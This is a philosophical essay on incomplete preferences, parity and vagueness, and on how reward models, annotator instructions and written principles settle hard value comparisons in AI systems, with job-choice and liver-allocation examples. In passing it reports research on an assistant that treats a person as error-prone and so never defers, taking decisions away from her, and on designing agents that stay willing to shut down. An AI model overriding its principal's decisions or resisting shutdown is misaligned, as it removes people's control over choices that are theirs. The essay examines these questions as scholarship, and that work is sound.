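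The same kind of waste can occur when no option comes back in a worse form. Suppose a self-driving car can save 10 seconds on one trip at the cost of 12 units of jolting, and 12 seconds on another trip at the cost of 10 units. If it takes the first trade and refuses the second, it has saved 10 seconds for 12 units, when the opposite choices would have saved 12 seconds for 10. At any exchange rate that makes the first trade worth taking, the second is worth taking too, so a car with fixed weights never does this. A car that picks new weights for each trip sometimes will. (This assumes that seconds and jolts simply add up across trips, which seems reasonable for a fleet but less so for someone's careers.)

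### Chang's defence of changing direction

Chang calls this kind of loss *normative leakage*. In her example, someone chooses interior design over investment banking and a moment later switches to a banking job that is identical to the first but has no year-end bonus. Chang agrees with Broome that if hard comparisons are vague, this switch is a mistake. No sharpening of "better" supports both choices, because each sharpening is consistent and transitive, and changing sharpenings between choices would mean using "better" in different senses. She thinks this is a reason to reject the view that hard comparisons are vague, because on her account the person has made no mistake.

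Chang's reason is that people sometimes change direction and end up worse off, as when someone leaves a career, tries something else, and returns on worse terms. She sees no error in this because she thinks people decide such things for themselves when comparisons are hard. In her words, "the freedom to leak normativity is what hard cases are for." Broome can attribute the error to the two choices together, but he still has to say that there was one.

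Broome and Chang disagree less in practice than these verdicts suggest. Both allow the woman to take A- on Tuesday, but Broome holds that she has then acted impermissibly at some point over the two days, and Chang denies it. If she has learned nothing new and merely wants a change, Chang's verdict seems closer to how most people would judge a friend. Chang's verdict seems less plausible if she switches every week.

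Chang does require that the options really be on a par, and holds that too much leakage undermines a person's agency. But the first condition restricts only individual swaps. In the sequence that turned A into a job with 6 and 2, each job is on a par with the one before it, yet the last is far worse than the first. Chang therefore also needs a limit on the total loss, which would have to take earlier choices into account.

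If she is right, a system with a fixed weight forces the woman to be constant when she need not be. With a weight of 0.45, the system refuses A- and would go on refusing similar jobs for years, whatever she came to want. This is an objection to overruling her change of mind, but it does not support a system that draws fresh weights, since a random draw is not her decision to change direction. The fixed weight would do no harm if she could reset it, although each reset could bring a loss like the one in the table.

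### Why commitment is only a partial protection

If the jobs are on a par, each of the woman's choices is determinately permissible and Broome's argument about sharpenings doesn't apply, so something else would have to protect her from the loss. Chang says that an earlier commitment can, because if the woman commits to security on Monday, she may have more reason on Tuesday to keep B than to take A-.

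Broome thinks this only partly solves the puzzle. The values people create for themselves can conflict with each other and with their other values, so a person who has made all her commitments may still face hard comparisons. Only total devotion to a single value would remove them all. She may also drift into B without committing to anything, in which case Monday's choice gives her no new reason on Tuesday. Broome agrees with Chang that making a decision is not itself a commitment, because deciding to do something differs from deciding that one ought to do it.

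Intentions give some protection too. Someone who takes B normally forms an intention to stay in that job. Intentions tend to persist, and Broome thinks it irrational to drop one without thinking. But that person can reconsider on Tuesday and rationally change her mind.

Rabinowicz's account, on which parity means that either preference is permissible, seems to do better. No permissible ordering ranks B above A and A- above B, so a person who made both choices according to her preferences would have an impermissible set of preferences. Broome asks why a permissible set can't contain a cycle. One answer is that cyclic preferences lead people to give up something and end with a worse version of it, but that is the outcome the account was supposed to explain. Another relies on Rabinowicz's later view of preferences as differences in strength of favouring, which can't form a cycle. In that case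 the woman must have changed her preferences overnight, and it is hard to see why that would be impermissible. A system with a fixed weight is protected because nobody has changed the weight. This is a more reliable safeguard than a person's memory of what she intended, but it doesn't settle whether the woman ought to have kept the same preferences.

### A bonus in one of two boxes

Risk produces a different problem. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) starts from cases where a person prefers neither of two options, and still prefers neither after a small improvement to either one. In the resulting puzzle, a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds A and which holds B, and the right-hand box also gets a small bonus. If the bonus is 0.4 points of interest, then B with the bonus (B+) scores 4.4 for interest and 8 for security.

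| Box | Heads | Tails | Expected score at weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | B | 6.0 |
| Right | B+ | A+ | 6.0 + 0.4w |

A system with any acceptable weight takes the right-hand box, because that box's expected score is between 6.16 and 6.24 and the other box's is 6.0. If betterness is vague, the right-hand box is therefore determinately better.

If the gaps in the woman's preferences are not due to vagueness, the answer is disputed. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) sets out two principles that conflict here. *Stochastic dominance* requires her to prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers. The right-hand box gives her the same even chance of each type of job, with a bonus on both, so she must prefer it. *Statewise maximality* permits her not to prefer a gamble if, however the coin lands, she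 may have no preference for its outcome over the alternative. She would be comparing B+ with A on heads and A+ with B on tails, and both comparisons are hard, so she need not prefer the right-hand box.

The argument for the second principle is that she knows she would not prefer the contents of the right-hand box if she could see into both, so she has no reason to prefer that box now. Francis and Gustafsson answer that people can't always adopt the attitudes they know they would have with full information. Suppose one ticket gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. She knows she will prefer one ticket to the other once the coin has landed, but beforehand she should be indifferent between them. Defenders of statewise maximality would have to explain why she should defer to her future lack of preference between the boxes but not to her future lack of indifference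 between the tickets.

Averaged over the two sides of the coin, both boxes offer 6 for security, but the right-hand box offers 6.4 for interest and the left-hand box offers 6. Taking the bonus is therefore at least as good on average for everything she values, even though no single outcome on the right is better overall than its counterpart on the left. This seems the most persuasive reason for taking it, because it doesn't require her to rank A against B.

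Francis and Gustafsson also give a formal argument, which starts from a job Z that is worse than A and B in both respects. If a coin will give her either A or Z, it shouldn't matter to her which side brings which. The same goes for B and Z. Now consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Z |
| 2 | Z | B | A |
| 3 | B | Z | A |
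| 4 | B | A | Z |

Each gamble comes from the one above it by swapping Z with A or with B, so she should be indifferent at every step and, by transitivity, between the first gamble and the last. Both of those give Z in state 3, so that state can't matter to the comparison. The remaining states form an even gamble between A and B, with the sides reversed. So it shouldn't matter to her which side of a coin brings A and which brings B. She can therefore swap the contents of the left-hand box without making it worse, and the right-hand box is then better whichever way the coin lands.

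An opponent can reject transitivity for preferences with gaps, or the principle that lets us ignore state 3, but both moves have serious drawbacks. *Statewise maximality* has its defenders, however, and *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops an impossibility result showing that no decision theory that allows this kind of ambivalence can satisfy a handful of constraints that each seem plausible, so we have to give up some intuition whichever box she takes.

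A designer who wants a system to respect gaps should also avoid a tempting shortcut, which is to ignore every state in which neither outcome is preferred and go by the states that are left. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to cycles:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B | A |
| Y | A | A+ | B |
| W | B | A | A+ |

X has a better outcome than Y in state 1, and their outcomes in the other two states are hard to compare, so the shortcut ranks X above Y. For the same reason, it ranks Y above W and W above X. A weighted sum avoids this cycle because it gives all three gambles the same expected score.

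### Sure loss and money pumps

A *money-pump argument* is meant to show that certain preferences are irrational because someone with them can be induced to make trades that leave her worse off in some respect and better off in none, even if she knows all the offers in advance. This is easy with cyclic preferences, since she would pay a little for each step around the cycle. Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* uses such arguments to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness.

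The woman's week is the simplest money pump against incomplete preferences. But she could have kept A on Monday or B on Tuesday without acting against any preference, so a trader who hoped to exploit her might only swap one good job for another. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on arguments about advanced AI, points out that she can remove even this risk with a policy of never choosing an option she prefers less than one she has already turned down, which means refusing A- after turning down A.

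The essay argues that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. The agent only moves on to a later choice if at least one of the results there is no worse than anything it is giving up, so the policy always leaves it something to choose. The agent also never has to pass over an excluded option for an allowed one that it likes less. An excluded option is worse than something the agent turned down, so by transitivity anything worse than the excluded option is also worse than what it turned down, and the policy excludes that too.

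A longer series seems to trap her more firmly. Suppose she holds A and knows that she will get four offers in turn, with the series ending as soon as she accepts one:

1. A-
2. A--, which is slightly worse than A-
3. B
4. B-

If she refuses everything, she keeps A. Suppose also that she is cautious, and avoids any choice that might leave her worse off than a sure alternative and can't leave her better off. At the last offer she might take B-, since neither B- nor A is better than the other. So at the third offer she takes B, because refusing it might leave her with B-. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between A-- and B, and she might take A--. So at the first offer she takes A-, because refusing it might leave her with A--. She ends up with A-, which is worse than the A she could have kept.

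This argument works only if she can't rely on herself. Under the policy from the essay, she would refuse A-- after refusing A-, and refuse B- after refusing B. She can predict this, so she has no reason to be cautious and can turn down the first offer. A serious objection to calling the policy a requirement of rationality is that what she turned down on Monday shouldn't matter on Tuesday, because A is gone and she only has to choose among the remaining jobs. This objection fits Broome's view that she may take A- after thinking again. For an engineer, though, it is enough that the policy prevents the loss and that a machine can follow it.

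The conditions matter more in practice. The policy can exclude every option when a system has made a mistake or gets an offer it didn't foresee. For example, if the system took C over B and is then offered B-, both of its options are worse than the B it declined. The sensible exception is to take the better of the two, which is B-. The system also has to keep a record of what it has declined, and someone has to decide how long an old refusal should count.

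Avoiding forced losses is also a weak standard. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an article about designing agents that stay willing to shut down, distinguishes *unexploitability* from *opportunism*. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The woman's preferences don't force her to lose A, so her week doesn't show that she is exploitable, but she wasn't opportunistic. The article proposes a rule for series of choices that is meant to secure both properties. A comment on the article objects that an agent following the rule in effect chooses a plan when someone turns it on, and afterwards acts as though its preferences were complete.

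The policy of not going below a declined option leaves more freedom than that. After the woman takes B over A, she can still make the opposite choice in the identical trade between D and E, because neither of those jobs is worse than anything she has refused. No single weight allows both choices. But in a series of choices that could lead to a loss, an agent with gaps that follows the policy behaves like one with a fixed ordering. A system that keeps several orderings would need some policy of this kind, while one with a single ordering gets the same protection without having to remember past offers.

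Protection from money pumps is not evidence that the ordering is good. A system with a weight of 0.7 has the same protection, even though that weight makes it unfaithful in choice.

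## What does training on human preferences do to indecision?

Developers of language models usually rely on human choices instead of picking a weight such as 0.55 by hand. They have the model write two answers to the same request, ask a person which is better, and repeat this many times. They use the choices to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The person usually has to pick one of the two answers, so the data don't record when neither seemed better.

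### From choices to scores

The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Each option x has a score s(x), and the chance that a person chooses x over y is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

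Suppose many people with values like the woman's compare three of the jobs. They split evenly between A and B, and also between A+ and B, because both comparisons are hard. They choose A+ over A 95% of the time. No set of scores fits all three results, because the even splits require the three jobs to have the same score, while the 95% result requires A+ to be about 2.94 above A. If each comparison appears equally often, the best fit puts A+ about 0.66 above B and A about 0.66 below it.

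| Comparison | People's choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. The reward model underpredicts A+'s win rate against A by 16 percentage points, so it has to overpredict A+'s win rate against B by the same amount. People showed no preference between B and either version of A, but the model scores A+ above B and B above A. A system trained to maximise the score would choose the higher-scoring option every time.

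The result also depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compare A+ with A ten times as often as each other pair, the prediction for A+ over B rises to 78%, so more evidence about a clear case strengthens a preference that people don't have. If they instead compare each hard pair ten times as often as A+ with A, that prediction falls to 54%, but the prediction for A+ over A also falls, to 57%, and a preference that nearly everyone shares almost disappears. Designers choose these proportions, as well as the rules people follow when they label answers.

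A system that follows the learned ordering among these three jobs is still faithful in choice, because that ordering (A+, B, A) is the one a weight of 0.49 would give. But reading the 66% as a mild public preference for A+ over B would be wrong.

### When indecision looks like irrationality

Bradley–Terry is one of several models in which people maximise a single utility function and sometimes make mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common version in alignment research, *Boltzmann rationality*. The probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect optimisation. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with β times expected utility as the score. On such a model,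 someone who wavers between two jobs either values them almost equally or is prone to error, but neither is true of the woman.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, turn this worry into a proof. They assume a fully rational person with two utility functions, who finds two options incomparable when each is better on one of the functions. If she has to choose anyway, she adds the two utilities together using a weight. She can't hold that weight perfectly steady, so each choice draws it afresh from a Beta distribution (a distribution over numbers from 0 to 1) with mean t. When the weight varies only a little, the chance that she picks x over y is approximately

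Φ(average lead of x / (τ × |lead on utility 1 − lead on utility 2|))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the average lead weights the two leads by t and 1 − t, and τ is approximately the standard deviation of her weight. A learner that assumes a single utility function will model her as trying to maximise the average but making mistakes. These apparent mistakes are most frequent when the options involve a trade-off, because the two leads then have opposite signs and differ greatly.

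For the job offers, we can use the scores at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 as the two utilities and let the weight between them vary around one half with a standard deviation of 0.1. A+ then leads each of A and B by an average of 0.2. Its leads over A on the two utilities are 0.16 and 0.24, so she almost always chooses A+. Its leads over B are −0.64 and 1.04, so she chooses A+ only about 88% of the time. A model that assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison can't account for this difference, because the average lead is the same in both.

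The mistake can lead an AI assistant to take decisions away from the person. Benavoli and colleagues also show that an assistant that is certain of someone's utilities, but regards her as error-prone, never does best by leaving a decision to her. An assistant that tracks its own uncertainty may still defer. If people can report that two options are incomparable, a rational person no longer looks error-prone, and deferring to her is never dominated.

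The paper concludes that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start" because it collects forced choices. That is too strong if it means the resulting system must choose badly, since the learned ordering of the three jobs was acceptable. The proof also relies on the weight varying. If the woman settled every hard comparison with the same weight, her choices would be consistent, and a model trained on them would represent her preferences as complete. Her values would look sharper than they are, and no one could detect the mistake from the data.

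The paper also distinguishes incomparability from poor discernment, which makes people choose at random between options they can't tell apart. Someone with poor discernment would waver most between A and A+, which are nearly identical, but the woman wavers between A and B. So repeated choices over well-chosen pairs contain some evidence of why people waver, but a model with one constant level of noise can't use it.

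### What a single choice can mean

A system often has only one recorded choice to learn from, which creates what Wang calls the *unreliability problem*. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, may have found the comparison hard and picked arbitrarily, or may have found it hard at first and come to prefer Lisbon after more thought. The record is the same in each case, and a system that learns from it will treat the choice as a settled preference. That could matter the following year, when the person who picked arbitrarily might be just as happy with a suggestion to visit Barcelona.

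Wang doubts that offering "no preference" as a third answer would solve the problem, because it covers both indifference and hard comparisons. A separate label for "incommensurable" would help only if people could tell hard comparisons from indifference and from uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work. Teaching a whole population to do this is hardly feasible, and a few experts would be unrepresentative and lack democratic legitimacy.

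This seems too pessimistic, because the small-improvement test doesn't require any theory. Researchers can ask anyone who answers "neither is better" whether they would prefer a slightly improved version of one option. Ordinary people can answer this extra question, though their answers don't reveal whether the comparison is vague or the options are on a par.

The learning method also has to use the new answer, "neither is better." If designers count it as half a win for each option, the Bradley–Terry fit is the same as it was for the even splits, with the same invented preferences.

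### Why an even split does not show a hard comparison

A model's probabilities are not a reliable guide to indecision. *Entropy* measures how evenly a system spreads probability over its possible answers, and with two answers it is highest at 50% each. Wang argues that high entropy is not a sign of a hard choice, because uncertainty and equality produce it too. A model may split evenly over which of two isotopes has the longer half-life because it lacks the information, and over two identical apples because they are equally good. Low entropy doesn't rule out a hard comparison either, since a system with a fixed weight of 0.55 takes A over B every time, however hard the comparison is.

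An even split may come only from a model's bias towards the first or second answer. Researchers usually present each pair of options in both orders to cancel out this bias. But Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, point out that a model which always answers "B" will then appear to choose each option exactly half the time. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, with 40 responses to each. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials in each order, so it scored exactly 50%.

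Won and colleagues' index of how strongly a model commits runs from 0, for an even split on every dilemma, to 1, for always taking the same side. In a setup that left little room for reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06 and favoured the same letter on all 18 dilemmas, whichever order the options came in. With reasoning enabled, its index rose to 0.63, and it favoured the same letter in both orders on 22% of the dilemmas. Won and colleagues claim only that the first score measured the model's choice of letters, not that the second gives its true values. They recommend reporting how often a model keeps the same letter when the options swap places, which is an easy check to add.

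### Do more capable models have sharper preferences?

Recent experiments on models' own preferences start from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and presented each pair in both orders. Larger models were more decisive and more consistent across framings of the same comparison. In the largest models, preference cycles fell below 1% of sampled triples. A single utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

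The paper treats growing decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete. Its evidence for transitivity is direct, but its evidence for completeness is much weaker, because answers limited to "A" or "B" can't show when a model's preferences leave the two options unranked. A decisive answer might reflect a preference or an arbitrary but consistent pick.

A decline in position bias could also explain some of the trend. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models are much less affected by the position of an answer in multiple-choice tests. Averaging over both orders makes position bias look like an even split between the options, so a model that loses this bias will look more decisive even if its preferences haven't changed.

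Position bias probably doesn't explain the whole trend. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The tasks included answering Quora questions and professional work from 44 occupations. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a term for position bias, and still found that cycles became rarer and preferences stronger as capability increased. But the models again had to choose, and the researchers measured strength by how far the *fitted* probabilities lay from 50%. As the job example shows, a fit can predict 66% where the actual choices were evenly split.

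The word "completeness" can also mean something much weaker in this literature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. They measure completeness as the probability that a model answers with one of the labels on offer, so a model that picked between "A" and "B" at random would get a perfect score. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option to another position could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the first two to the other. The rankings mostly stayed the same, and the instability was visible only when a model was close to indifferent.

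For questions without a right answer, such as what to name a child, the wording can matter more. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs had strong and reproducible preferences, but that seemingly unimportant changes to a question could radically alter them. A model can therefore give a sharp answer to each version of a question without having one ordering behind all its answers.

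### One noisy ordering or several?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a single ordering plus random noise could explain models' choices. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were subjective (which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should sacrifice) and two were factual (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life).

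The test is in effect the small-improvement test applied to frequencies, and it uses a property called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Suppose each option has a fixed score, and independent noise of the same kind affects every option. If x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The people who compared jobs violate this condition. A+ beats A 95% of the time and A beats B 50% of the time, so A+ should beat B at least 95% of the time, but it does so only 50%.

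All seven models showed significant violations on the tasks they were tested on, even when the researchers fixed the wording and the order of the options. But this isn't evidence of hard comparisons, because the violations also occurred on questions about city populations and half-lives, which have one correct answer, and patchy knowledge could produce the same pattern.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with several orderings. For each choice, the model picks one ordering at random and usually follows it, but leaves some choices to chance. Two equally likely orderings, A+ > A > B and B > A+ > A, are enough for the job example. If one choice in ten is a coin toss and the rest follow the selected ordering, the predictions are 50%, 50% and 95%, which match people's choices perfectly.

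Such mixtures of orderings often predicted models' choices better than a single ordering. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For the jokes, the effective number for Gemma 4 31B was 3.1, so a model can look perfectly sharp in one domain but not in another. The researchers say that models behave *as if* they had several orderings, but make no claim about the mechanism.

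A mixture of orderings can resemble a set of admissible sharpenings without being one. The two orderings in the job example are equally consistent with a population in which half the people firmly prefer B and one in which every individual wavers. A model that selects a new ordering for each answer can also make the same kind of wasteful swap as the system that drew a new weight for each choice. Because each user sees only one answer at a time, that answer can look like a firm preference.

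### When models can answer "neither"

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) asked the same model to rate its preference between saving a person from one country or another, for every pair of 11 countries. It ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

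Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format largely produced the ranking. A defender of the original result could reply that models have simply learned to give the neutral answer on sensitive topics, and Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. The experiment doesn't settle this. It also doesn't show that the model can recognise a hard comparison, because "no preference" between two lives most naturally means that they are equally valuable.

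Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Mind the Gap*. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral. They then compared each model's ranking of the values with its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions. This suggests that many of its forced answers to those questions carried little information.

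When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The researchers had left neutral answers out of the rankings, so too few decisive choices remained. The high rates of neutrality also overstate how much is indeterminate, because someone with a perfectly sharp ordering of actions could still say that whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on what is at stake.

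An assistant also needs to recognise gaps in other people's preferences. Suppose it knows only that the woman ranks A+ above A, A above C and B above C. It can't infer whether she prefers A to B. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested four models on problems of this kind in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. Accuracy was much lower when the given preferences didn't determine an answer than on matched questions where they did, and in several settings it was close to zero.

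All four models made the same error when comparing bundles. If neither bundle was better item by item, they nearly always favoured the one with the single most-preferred item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained 20. They seldom identified this as an assumption. With single items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave an answer that didn't follow or rejected the question as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's open-weight 120B model tended to declare items incomparable too soon, missing chains of preferences that connected them. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini, but Claude then chose it even when the question could be answered. Newer models may do better.

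Someone who hasn't stated a ranking of her values may still have one. But an assistant that fills in unstated rankings without saying so is unlikely to accurately report when someone has no ranking.

Wang argues that no study has shown that language models can identify incommensurable options, because choices alone don't distinguish such options from equal or uncertain ones. The experiments with neutral answers don't refute this, but they would be more informative if they included the small-improvement test. After a model answers that neither A nor B is better, the researchers could replace A with a slightly better version, A+, and ask again. A model that had recognised a hard comparison should still answer that neither option is better, while ranking A+ above A.

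## Which choices of sharpening must a designer justify?

A reward model trained on forced choices ranks options that people left unranked, and its ranking depends on which pairs the designers showed people and how often. Few designers would call that a decision about values. A weight of 0.55 in a configuration file is easier to notice, but it settles open comparisons in the same way. Someone who asks a designer to justify either one could be asking any of three things:

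- Does a reason favour this sharpening over the others? If the woman's values are vague between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, nothing in them favours 0.55 over 0.54.
- Does the designer have the authority to decide?
- Do the people affected deserve an explanation?

A designer who picks a weight inside the acceptable range must still justify the choice, even though no better weight exists. For example, a patient who doesn't get a liver because of the resulting rule can fairly ask who set it and why.

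### Where designers settle what values leave open

A designer must justify the scale used to measure each objective as well as its weight, because the scale can affect the result just as much. McDermott and Balfour (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Update, Summer 2024*, describe an American committee's plan to rank patients waiting for a liver by a single score. The committee wanted small adults to have the same access to transplants as everyone else. One option gave points to adults in the bottom 15% for body surface area, and another added further points for the bottom 5%. Both options sharpen the phrase "small enough to be at a disadvantage", and an adult at the 16th percentile gets no points for size under either.

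A designer also needs rules for ties. In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues simulated rules that subtract a penalty for distance from a patient's urgency score. One version rounds distances to the nearest 50 nautical miles, so that trivial differences in location don't matter, and breaks ties by how long patients have been listed. Two equally urgent patients at 130 and 160 miles then tie, and the one listed longer comes first. But equally urgent patients at 124 and 126 miles don't tie, because their distances round to 100 and 150. The tie-break isn't neutral either, because it favors patients who have waited longer.

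Defaults can matter just as much. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) discusses an early dispute about Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photos. Rekognition wrongly matched some members, and 40% of those wrongly matched were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for high-risk tasks. A lower threshold finds more true matches but also more false ones, so whoever sets it is making a trade-off for the people in the photos.

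Dobbe and colleagues argued that "safe" was vague in the dispute between Amazon and the ACLU, because it could mean keeping agreements with Amazon's customers or protecting the public. They used Chang's idea of parity to analyse such cases, without claiming that it was the best theory, and proposed giving the people affected ways to dissent while developers design, train and deploy a system. The paper does not distinguish vagueness, parity and disagreement. Amazon and the ACLU disagreed, but neither seems to have found the comparison hard. Ways to dissent are still useful when a comparison is hard, because they affect who has the authority to settle it.

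Developers of language models also settle open comparisons when they choose and instruct annotators, the people who judge a model's answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. This method leaves the sharpening largely to whoever takes the job. The paper also notes that OpenAI chose annotators partly by how far they agreed with its own researchers, which brings the sharpening closer to those researchers' views.

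### How much do written principles decide?

Some developers write down principles for a model, such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm", and have people or other models judge its answers by them. The principles often conflict. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An annotator who puts expert help first will prefer an answer that sends the user to a doctor, while one who puts reducing anxiety first will prefer one that recommends rest. Buyl and colleagues call this freedom to decide which principle takes priority *alignment discretion*, by analogy with judicial discretion.

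They sort pairs of answers into three groups. In a *consensus*, at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other. In a *conflict*, different principles favour different answers. In a case of *indifference*, no principle favours either. They applied 21 principles to two public datasets of human choices, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured. Between 15% and 20% of the pairs were conflicts.

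Buyl and colleagues then measured how human and AI annotators used their discretion. *Discretion arbitrariness* is how often an annotator goes against a consensus. *Principle supremacy* is how often an annotator sides with one principle when it conflicts with another. The researchers used these rates to fit a priority for each principle, much as chess ratings are fitted to game results. *Discretion discrepancy* is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders.

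| Annotator | Against consensus, HH | Against consensus, PKU | Discrepancy with humans, HH | Discrepancy with humans, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (general preference) | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward models trained on the data | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
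| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models learned the human priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with them did not. Llama's discrepancy on HH was 71.2% after this training, up from 69.0% before it. Both figures are worse than chance, since two random rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs. A designer who takes great care over principles and annotators may therefore still release a model with quite different priorities, so someone has to measure what the model does when principles conflict, as well as justify the documents.

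A designer also changes the ranking of principles by asking annotators "Which answer is safer?" instead of "Which is better?" The PKU annotators gave a general preference and also said which answer was more helpful and which was safer. The priorities behind their general preferences differed from those behind their helpfulness labels on 25.6% of pairs of principles, and from those behind their safety labels on 32.1%.

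I would be cautious about the word "arbitrariness", though.

The human figure of 28.9% doesn't show that people chose at random, because annotators may have been responding to values missing from the 21 principles. Neither dataset came with a complete list. A consensus can also rest on a single principle when the other 20 favor neither option. GPT-4o's score is low mainly because it was also the judge. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that many choices against a consensus are better described as misreading or ignoring the principles.

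Wang points out that the share of conflicts doesn't measure how many comparisons are hard either, because a conflict between principles may be an easy trade-off, like the one between jobs B and C.

Longer or more detailed lists of principles don't remove the need for discretion. Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles reduces indifference but probably creates more conflicts, while making principles more specific reduces conflicts but may leave more cases uncovered. How the list is applied also matters. According to Anthropic's account of an early constitution for its Claude models, quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the model "pulls one of these principles each time" it critiques or compares answers in training. If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, a list with four principles about harm and one about helpfulness makes harm four times as likely to be drawn as helpfulness.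 The number of principles on each topic then acts as a weight, even if nobody meant it to.

### The limits of the acceptable range

The range of acceptable weights, 0.4 to 0.6, is a claim about the woman's values, and a designer can get it wrong. A weight of 0.7 makes the system choose C over B, although C is worse for her at every acceptable weight. A designer who picks 0.7 can't say that no other weight was more correct, because every weight in the range was. So a designer must always give a reason for thinking that the chosen weight is acceptable, even when there is no reason to prefer it to others in the range.

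Clear cases provide such reasons. If the woman is sure that B is better than C, any weight above 0.625 is wrong. Each further clear case can rule out more weights, and a designer can collect these cases without asking her for a number.

A strict ranking of principles often fails this test. Buyl and colleagues mention recent work that gives some principles complete supremacy over others. If interest always came before security, C would beat B because it scores 7 for interest and B scores 4. The rule would settle every conflict, but it wouldn't be a sharpening of her values. Some principles may deserve complete supremacy (the European Union's prohibition of torture is absolute), but a designer has to argue for it in each case.

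A weight can also be outside the range because the designer had someone else in mind. Suppose one user's acceptable weights run from 0.2 to 0.3 and another's from 0.7 to 0.8, and the designer compromises on 0.5, which is outside both ranges. Given a choice between job A and a job with 5 for interest and 6 for security, the system scores A at 6.0 and the other job at 5.5, although the other job is better for the first user at every acceptable weight. The system also ranks B above a job with 6 for interest and 5 for security, although that job is better for the second user at every acceptable weight.

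### Livers, lungs and the efficient frontier

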